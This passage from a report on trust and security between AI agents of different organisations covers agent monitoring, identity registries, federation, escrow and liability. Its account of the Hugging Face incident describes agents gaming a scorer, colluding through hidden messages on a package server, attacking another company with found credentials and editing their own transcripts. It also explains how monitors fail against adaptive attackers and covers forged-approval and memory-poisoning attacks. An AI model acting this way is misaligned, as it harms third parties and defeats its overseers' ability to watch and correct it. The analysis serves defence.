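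The ranking rule excludes a fixed number of agents in the first round, even if all of them are honest, so the error rates from teams with three attackers don't apply to ordinary teams. The detector was also trained on questions with known answers, which makes it better suited to detecting misleading answers than leaks. For example, an agent that translated a contract perfectly but sold its contents would rank near the top.

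None of these three systems was tested against an attacker who adapted to it. Three of the attacks on SentinelNet were absent from its training data, but they were existing attacks, not ones designed to defeat it. Feng and Pan argue that SentinelNet would cope with attackers who imitate good answers, distort the debate gradually or collude, but they didn't test this. DynaTrust's sleeper agents followed fixed triggers, and the paper concedes that colluding agents who dominate one field of expertise could approve each other's instructions. Since an attacker who knows how a monitor detects attacks can change its behaviour to avoid detection, the systems' success rates against fixed attacks probably overstate how well they would do against adaptive ones.

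### A reviewer that becomes too suspicious

An attacker can do damage just by making a reviewer suspicious. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a system of four agents. The Supervisor, an ordinary program, passes each task along a fixed route. The Researcher gathers information, the Validator decides whether to approve the task, and the Executor carries it out on a database of email records. The test used 36 safe tasks and 24 unsafe ones.

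In one attack, called agent hijacking, the Researcher retrieves a document that contains a forged approval with a confidence score and a claim about its source. In the other, called memory poisoning, an attacker replaces the Validator with a routine that forges approvals.

Safin and colleagues introduce the Judgment Bypass Rate to measure whether an attack defeats the review:

Judgment Bypass Rate = (unsafe tasks whose review the attack bypassed) / (all unsafe tasks under attack)

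They report this separately from the share of unsafe tasks that the Executor carries out, because a later check can stop an action after the review has failed. Here, that later check was authorization by ordinary code outside the model. The averages over three runs were:

| Attack | Defences | Judgment Bypass Rate | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
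| Memory poisoning | Authorization | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent hijacking | None | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Agent hijacking | Authorization | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Agent hijacking | Authorization and Observer | 4.2% | 0% | 7.4% |

The forged document never got an unsafe task approved. But the Validator treated the forgery as a warning sign and rejected about half of the safe tasks too. An attacker who wanted only to disrupt the firm's work would have succeeded. Authorization can't explain the fall from 59.3% to 49.1%, because it can only block tasks that the Validator has already approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference to variation in the Validator's judgement.

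The Observer in the last row is an extra call to the same language model, placed between the Researcher and the Validator. It removes any claim that somebody has already approved the task and leaves the other details in place. The Validator then approved most of the safe tasks. It also approved 4.2% of the unsafe ones, or one in 24, apparently because removing the forged claim also removed a sign that something was wrong. The authorization check stopped all of these. Without that check, adding the Observer would have let through many more safe tasks but also a few unsafe ones.

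Safin and colleagues separately tested the two parts of a system's authorization against memory poisoning by an attacker who had the signing key. One part was a signed token for each approval, and the other was a fixed policy on which actions the system may take. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task, but the tokens alone stopped none because the attacker could sign new ones. Signed tokens could still stop an attacker without the key, but the experiment didn't test that.

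The policy's perfect result partly reflects the test's design, because the researchers derived their main policy from the same labels they used to grade the results. A second policy, written by hand without the labels, also classified all 60 tasks correctly, but the same group wrote both that policy and the tasks.

The 49.1% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 70%. The forged documents were easy for the Observer to detect because each one openly claimed that somebody had approved the task. In a separate test on 120 documents, it distinguished all the forged documents from the clean ones. Safin and colleagues warn against expecting the same performance when an attacker adapts.

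### What a monitor can't compare or see

A new agent has no past behaviour to use as a baseline. The firm could compare Quickword with other translation agents, but then an honest agent with an unusual way of working would look suspicious. If the firm collects a baseline first and Quickword is hostile from the first day, its hostile behaviour becomes part of what counts as normal. An agent that runs for only one job never builds its own baseline, so the monitor has to use the record of similar agents.

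Updates make behavioural monitoring harder, even for agents with a long history. After a change of model, an agent may call its tools in a different order or open more files for the same job. If the monitor keeps the old baseline, it will raise false alarms about the new version. If it learns a new baseline from live work, it may treat a hijacking during that period as normal behaviour. The operator can avoid some of these errors by first running the new version on test jobs and building the baseline from its behaviour there, but an outside customer may not know that an update has happened.

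Permitted steps that add up to harm are even harder to recognise when different agents take them. *When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a review of 197 works by Rui Yang, Junjie Xu and colleagues, describes attacks in which harmless fragments of a request become harmful in combination, and others in which truthful reports lead a group to a false belief. A monitor attached to one agent can miss such attacks. A monitor with a wider view can follow more of the chain, but everyone involved has to trust it with more of their data. For example, it may need to read contract 17 to follow it from the firm's folder to a seller, and the contract could then leak from the monitor as well.

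The review also points out that agents with the same model or sources can agree without providing independent evidence. In a jury like DynaTrust's, a message that misleads one juror may mislead the rest if they all run on the same model.

A monitor that is a language model has to read the attacker's text to judge it. He et al. acknowledge that their monitor is open to the same kinds of manipulation as the agents it watches, and they assume in their threat model that nobody has compromised it. They use fixed rules for some checks, such as whether an agent may call a particular tool, and the wording of a message cannot change how those rules are applied.

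### The Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated, but they all downloaded software packages through the same server, and some of them noticed traces of the others there. On 8 July, one agent began leaving messages in folder names on that server. By the end of 13 July, about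 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were mostly looking for a way to pass impossible tasks. They soon worked out how to generate the secret codes. The scoring program didn't check how they had obtained the codes, but they expected it to. After one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, others began searching the company's systems for clues about the scoring program. On 11 July, they ran their own code on the company's servers.

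Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had already been on the message board for at least four hours. METR found that agents joined while recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Checks on individual agents could have detected much of the attack itself. Uploading malicious files to another company's servers doesn't fit a task that allows an agent to exploit one weakness in one test program. OpenAI had switched off its filters for dangerous cybersecurity activity because the test required such activity. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it didn't investigate this.

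The preparation would have been harder to recognise from one agent's actions. An agent could post a message with only the permission to install packages, so a monitor that checked permissions would have found nothing wrong. The agents had just started, so they had no baseline of past behaviour. Comparing them with each other would have worked best on 8 July, when the message board had only about 50 users. By 11 July, attacking Hugging Face was normal behaviour on the board, so the comparison would have been less useful.

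A reviewer who read each agent's records separately would also have missed how the agents divided the work. METR traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work originating from the same coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of success but gave the others information about the scorer. A reviewer looking at only one of these agents might have mistaken this for an ordinary failure.

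The pattern of messages should have been the clearest sign, because isolated agents shouldn't exchange any. Monitoring for something that should never happen largely avoids the base-rate problem. But a graph built only from official channels would have shown no messages, since the agents exchanged them through a package server. They also shared files through outside services, so a monitor would have needed to cover every system that two agents could both reach.

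METR's investigation also shows how much judgement a language model needs for this work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the model's analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR didn't catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

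### Logs kept by the receiving system

Investigators can't always rely on an agent's own record. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, the agent had altered what the transcript showed about a command or its result. The alterations METR found were all small tests and easy to spot, but more careful ones would have been harder to find.

METR also had a copy of the messages stored on the package server, which the agents had used as their message board. The researchers used this copy to check how much activity was missing from the transcripts, which they couldn't have learned from the transcripts alone. They picked 100 messages from the server and searched the transcripts for the action that had created each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

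The same reasoning applies to the purchasing firm. Its file server can record that the translation agent read contract 17 at 10:02 and asked for contract 18 at 10:04. Quickword's operator can delete these requests from its own logs, but not from the firm's. If the two sets of logs disagree, the firm knows that something is wrong without asking a language model to interpret the agent's behaviour. However, the entries are useful only if authentication has correctly identified the agent.

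Agents that gain control of a receiving system may also be able to change its log. According to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator access to the machines running the package server by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have changed much, but can't rule it out. The receiving system can reduce this risk by immediately sending each log entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones.

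The receiver may have reasons to lie. A dishonest seller could add a second order to its log and demand another $40. If the purchasing agent gives each order a different number and signs it, the seller can't invent an order that passes the signature check. The seller can still delete an order it received, so the purchasing agent should ask for a signed receipt.

The firm's logs can show that Quickword downloaded the contract, but if Quickword then leaks a copy to a competitor, the only records of that transfer are on machines the firm doesn't control.

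## Trust between agents of organisations with no common authority

Suppose the purchasing firm finds a new translation agent, Clauseworks, whose operator is a small company in another country. Clauseworks has an agent card with a valid signature, its key is in protected hardware, and attestation shows that it runs the software its operator published. Clauseworks has never done a job, and no platform, regulator or industry body supervises both companies. The firm can't find anything wrong with Clauseworks, but the same checks would also find nothing wrong with an agent that a careful fraudster set up last week.

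### Where the proof stops

The signature on the card helps only if the firm has reason to believe that the public key belongs to Clauseworks. That reason is usually a certificate, which is another signed statement, so the firm also needs reason to believe whoever signed the certificate. The chain of statements can't continue forever, because the firm would never finish checking, and it can't be circular, because a fraudster could have created two companies that vouch for each other. It must end at a root of trust, a party or device whose statements the firm accepts without further proof.

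Somebody has to choose that root. On the web, browser and operating system makers do this by keeping lists of trusted certificate authorities. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority on those lists, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites that somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The browser makers removed DigiNotar, which ended the fraud but also invalidated the certificates of its honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government.

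A root's assurance also covers only what it has checked. Most certificate authorities check that an applicant controls a web address. The firm can therefore use Clauseworks's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right website, but not to find out who would pay for a leak.

### Amazon and Meta's shopping agent

Large companies have the same problem. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent that shops and books appointments for its users. Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse off its retail site. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026).

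Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short text in its web requests. Muse doesn't send this text and uses the customer's own login, so its visits look like the customer's. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine compares Amazon's rule to asking people to state their names at an unmonitored door. A bot can leave the text out or copy another agent's.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, said that outside applications should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Meta said in its launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, that "Muse has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because it uses credentials from secure storage without seeing them. If that is right, a malicious web page can't trick the model into revealing a password. But a hijacked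 Muse could still place orders while logged in, and to Amazon they would appear to come from the customer. Meta also says that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever it sends online. Amazon cannot verify either claim from the requests it receives.

It would be better if Meta signed Muse's requests with a key whose public half it publishes, and the customer authorised purchases up to a certain amount. Amazon would then know whose agent it was dealing with, which customer the agent was acting for and how much it was allowed to spend. But Amazon could also block Muse more reliably, so an agent that expects a shop to exclude it has a reason to stay unidentified, and better cryptography doesn't remove that reason.

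The dispute is partly about who may decide whether Muse can shop on Amazon, since the customer has agreed and Amazon has not. Hendrickson argues that outside agents should need a shop's consent, as food delivery apps do. Amazon's own tool for buying from other shops lets brands opt out, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, so brands are included by default. Amazon also builds shopping agents that compete with Muse, although that doesn't make its security concerns false. Digital Trends adds that a recent court ruling weakened Amazon's position under US anti-hacking law but left open claims that an agent breaches Amazon's terms of use.

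### Possible roots

Two organisations that want something better than a label and a block have several places to look for a root.

| Root of trust | Who can cheat | Who is shut out | How a bad agent is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government or industry registry | The registry's staff, and operators who deceive them | Operators who don't qualify, often foreign ones | The registry cancels the entry |
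| Federation of organisations | Any member that may vouch for others | Operators whom no member will vouch for | The member withdraws its statement |
| Open ledger | Anyone who opens many accounts | Almost nobody | Nobody can remove it, only warn others |
| Known operator with assets or a deposit | An operator that gains more than it can lose | Small and new operators | A court orders the operator to stop it |

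The same firm can use different roots for different jobs, and it can ask for two at once.

### National registries in China and Estonia

China published its first national standards for connecting agents in June 2026. They consist of seven "guiding" rules, which companies are not obliged to follow. The rules cover areas such as identity codes, how agents describe their abilities and how they find each other across systems. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that a conference in July issued more than 2,000 "unique and traceable" codes to agents in key industries. State television described the aim as a unified identity system for all AI agents, according to Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026).

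A registry that checks its applicants will grow more slowly than the open ERC-8004 registries, which contain many placeholders, but the checks can make it more useful. How much more depends on the checks, since a unique number shows only that two agents are different entries. A state that runs a registry can also give genuine codes to its own covert agents or cancel a critic's code. A foreign firm would have to accept that risk, and China plans to promote the standards abroad in English, Russian and Arabic.

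Estonia plans to identify the people behind AI agents. The Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) describes codes that would let an agent act for a person or company within set limits, such as viewing data without changing it or paying up to a fixed amount.

*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026), a personal account by a former Estonian digital official, explains why Estonia is well placed to record which owner an AI agent acts for. Every resident has a personal code that state registries, banks and pharmacies all use. The code isn't secret, and knowing it doesn't let anyone log in as that person. Estonians already record delegation as a link between two codes, with a scope and an end date. When an accountant files a company's taxes, the tax office's system shows who she is, what the company lets her do and until when, but if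 an agent does the same work with the owner's login, the system shows only the owner. Ilves describes a design in which each owner would get a second code for their software to use, however many agents they run or replace.

A relying party could use that second code, like any identifier for an operator, to find out whom to hold responsible, but not which copy of an agent has been hijacked.

The plan has shrunk since June. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that, as of late October, a bill would let private individuals voluntarily register one "agent code" each but would exclude companies at first. Clauseworks's operator therefore could not have registered even if it were Estonian. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, called the draft dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration achieves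 nothing unless agents also get a means of authentication as strong as the national ID card.

The lawyer Tikerpe, in *TI-agentidele "isikukoodide" andmise eelnõu on täiesti toores*, found that the October draft gave service providers no access to the register, so a bank that received an agent code could not have looked up whose code it was. The draft's list of data for the register also omitted the code itself.

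The minister responsible, Liina Vahtras, replied that the law has to come first so that it doesn't delay the technical work, and that the state can drop a voluntary scheme at little cost. This answers the worry about wasted money, but a voluntary scheme doesn't help a bank recognise the agents of people who never register. People can already connect their ID card to the agent's computer and give it their PINs, as Ansper points out in ERR's *Cybernetica arendusjuht*. The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026).

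### Federation between organisations

A federation spreads the work of vouching among many organisations. Federated login already lets an employee use a partner company's software without giving the partner a password, because the partner accepts a signed statement from the employer. According to an Infosecurity Magazine article, organisations haven't adopted any comparable protocol for agents.

The OpenID Foundation recommends building on OpenID Federation, its standard for deciding whose statements to accept. Suppose Clauseworks belongs to a translators' association, and the association belongs to a federation whose root, or trust anchor, the firm has accepted. The purchasing agent would check Clauseworks as follows:

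1. It fetches a signed file from Clauseworks that contains its public key and names the association.
2. It asks the association for a signed statement about Clauseworks, which repeats that key.
3. It asks the trust anchor for a signed statement about the association. This contains the association's key and any limits on its role, for instance that it may vouch only for translation agents.
4. It verifies the signatures, starting from the anchor's key, which it already has.

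An impostor can't get the association's statement without deceiving or hacking the association. To expel a bad agent, the association stops issuing statements about it, and the last one soon expires. If statements last 24 hours, the agent can keep passing the check for up to a day.

The weak point is the number of organisations that can vouch for others, because any one of them may fail. If a federation has 200 such organisations and each independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, the chance that at least one fails in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Limits like the one in step 3 don't make failures rarer, but they reduce the damage by stopping a careless translators' association, for example, from vouching for a fake bank.

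If the firm and Clauseworks have no trust anchor in common, OpenID Federation can't supply one. The OpenID Foundation expects large organisations to run their own anchors and smaller ones to use somebody else's as a service. The firm would then have to decide whether to accept Clauseworks's anchor, with little more information than it had about Clauseworks. This is still a better decision than judging Clauseworks alone, because the firm makes it once for a whole industry or country and can spend more time on it.

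Standards bodies disagree about how much of this needs inventing. According to Biometric Update, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said respondents to the agency's concept paper were divided between adapting existing standards and replacing them, with more preferring to adapt. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* could support the case for replacement. It criticises today's methods for relying on central platforms and bearer tokens, and for offering little support for lasting delegation or for audits across organisations.

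Adapting existing standards seems better than creating a new format for establishing trust between organisations with no common authority. The OpenID Foundation attributes many of the current risks to poor governance of trust, such as manually kept lists of approved parties and weak ways of revoking approval, rather than to token formats or the strength of encryption. A new format would not fix those problems. The Foundation has an interest in its own standard, but its view fits the case of Amazon and Meta, which could have exchanged signed requests using existing methods but lacked an agreement.

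### Ledgers and escrow

An open ledger appeals to parties that don't want to depend on a registry or an association. Its root of trust is a set of rules that many computers apply together, so no single official can forge an entry or refuse an applicant. Clauseworks could join today for the price of a transaction, but so could a fraudster with a thousand wallets, and the ledger would then preserve ratings that mean very little, as the ERC-8004 registries showed. Nobody can delete a bad agent, so other parties can only publish warnings, which rivals can forge as easily as praise.

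Ledgers work better for holding money. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ERC-8183, a draft standard that gives each job a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client puts the payment in escrow, the provider delivers, and the evaluator decides whether the provider gets paid. The firm could hire Clauseworks this way without knowing who runs it, and the most it could lose in payment is $40.

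Mao and colleagues warn that the evaluator is a new point of attack. If Clauseworks's operator secretly controls it, it will approve a nonsensical translation. The firm therefore has the same problem trusting the evaluator that it had trusting Clauseworks. The evaluator also has to read the translated contract to judge it, so it too can leak it. According to ERC-8183's designers, agents on one platform had paid each other over $3 million with no escrow or verification, although Mao and colleagues note that nobody has audited the figure.

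### Accountability against privacy

Reputation needs a lasting identifier, which makes an agent's owner traceable. That is a reasonable condition of doing business for a company like Clauseworks's operator, but a private person has much more privacy to lose. If an assistant books medical appointments, looks for jobs and donates to a political party under one traceable code, a government, an employer or a thief could assemble a detailed account of its owner's life.

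Sharing less data protects privacy only partly. By the end of 2026, each European Union member state must offer a digital identity wallet that lets people share only the details a transaction needs, according to Fakti.bg's *The European Digital Identity Bill Enters Parliament* (2026). A person could prove that they are over 18 without giving their name. But if two services receive the same identifier or signature along with that proof, they can still match their records.

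Personhood credentials are meant to avoid this. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues, who described them in *Personhood Credentials* (2024), ask for two properties. An issuer gives each person only one credential, and nobody, including the issuer, can connect the holder's activities at different services. One way to build such a credential is this:

1. An office checks a person's documents and makes sure that it hasn't already given them a credential.
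2. The person's device picks a secret number k. The office signs k in a sealed form, without seeing it.
3. To join a service, the device computes a label, H(k, service), where H is a hash function and "service" is the service's name.
4. The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the label comes from a number the office signed but reveals nothing else about that number.

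The same k always produces the same label at the same service. Someone who cheats on a translation market and tries to register again will have the label the market has already banned. A bank computes a different label from the same k, and the bank and the market can't tell that the two labels belong to one person.

For the same reason, the bank never learns about the fraud. The designers can adjust this through the name in step 3. If all translation markets use one shared name, a ban from one market applies in all of them, but the markets can also track each person across markets. A wider scope makes people more accountable and easier to watch in equal measure, so society has to choose the scope, which mathematics can't determine. Some designs add a sealed copy of the holder's name that a court can open. Whoever keeps the key then has to protect it from both hackers and governments.

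### Lent and sold credentials

A personhood credential shows that an issuer once dealt with a distinct person, but not that this person is present or controls what is done with the credential. If people will rent out their credentials for $10 each, an attacker who wants 1,000 identities needs $10,000. That is an obstacle to someone who previously paid a fraction of a cent for each false rating, but not to someone with a valuable target.

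In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya proposed deterring people from sharing credentials by tying all of a person's credentials together, so that anyone who shares one has to share them all. Few people would rent out a credential for voting on a website if the renter could also empty their bank account. Protected hardware can also keep k from leaving the owner's phone. Neither measure stops an owner who keeps the phone and answers challenges for a paying customer.

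The biometrics company iProov has released software that checks for a live face before an agent takes an important step, so that the agent can't approve its own request, according to Biometric Update. This is useful against a runaway agent, but not against a person who sells approvals, because that person can pass the check.

Lending is also the normal use with AI agents, because a person who wants an agent to act for them has to let it use some of their authority. A service can't easily tell an owner's own agent from a stranger's agent that rents the owner's label. Separate credentials for the agent would help if each one specified its limits and linked to the person's label.

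One person can also register many companies, so "one per person" doesn't mean one per operator. A market could require a personhood credential from whoever controls each company, but somebody would have to find out who that is, and an owner could pay a stand-in.

### Can liability replace technical trust?

People hire strangers every day without checking their cryptographic keys, partly because they can sue the people they hire. The firm could treat Clauseworks the same way and care only about who pays if something goes wrong.

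When liability works, it is a much stronger deterrent than reputation. Suppose again that a leak would cost the firm L = $50,000 and that a rival would pay g = $500 for the contract. If the firm has a chance q of tracing the leak and winning in court, and the operator has assets of W that the court can seize, leaking doesn't pay when

g < q × min(L, W)

If q is one in ten, an operator with $50,000 or more expects to lose $5,000, ten times what it would gain. By comparison, an agent's future business was worth only $38. Liability also works from the first day, when Clauseworks has no reputation to lose.

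If an operator has only $1,000 and a 10% chance of having to pay, it expects to lose $100, however large the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't deter it. Any operator can limit its losses this way by putting each agent into a separate company with almost no money. The threat also fails if suing abroad would cost the harmed firm more than it could hope to recover, because the operator knows that the firm won't sue.

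A deposit with a third party solves both problems, because the money is already set aside and the firm doesn't have to pursue it across a border. If money costs the operator 5% a year, the deposit of about $5,000 needed to deter this leak costs $250 a year, or the profit on 125 jobs at $2 each. That expense would be negligible for a large agency but might keep a newcomer from starting. Insurance could replace the deposit, but the insurer would want to inspect the operator first, and the firm would then be relying on the insurer's judgement and solvency.

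Neither money nor a court helps until somebody establishes who caused the damage. Signed requests and the receiver's logs can show which agent acted, and a registry can show who runs it, but these records don't establish who was at fault. If the firm's supplier hid an instruction in the contract and Clauseworks obeyed it, the supplier, the operator and the company that built the model could each blame the others. A rule that the operator always pays would simplify claims, and the operator could try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. But the rule would also make careful operators pay for attacks they couldn't have prevented.

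The law on who is responsible for an agent's actions is unsettled. At a conference in 2026, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules, Biometric Update reports. Those rules help shoppers dispute charges but don't help a firm whose contract has been leaked. Courts also have a long tradition of law on delegation, which they developed for human representatives such as estate agents. The head of Estonia's agent project says that the person remains responsible for what an agent does, according to ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes*, but the country's technology association complained in October that the bill didn't make this clear enough. In Russia, a draft strategy presented in November would have the government settle the legal status of agents' deals and who compensates for their mistakes,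 *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правовой статус ИИ-агентов при заключении сделок от имени владельцев* (2026) reports.

Money can't repair some kinds of harm, even when the liability rule is clear and the operator can afford to pay. The firm can be compensated for its contract, but a patient whose medical records an agent has published can't make them secret again. An agent that disables a hospital's computers may injure people before anyone files a claim. For jobs like these, the relying party needs limits that take effect before the damage happens, regardless of who has promised to pay for it.
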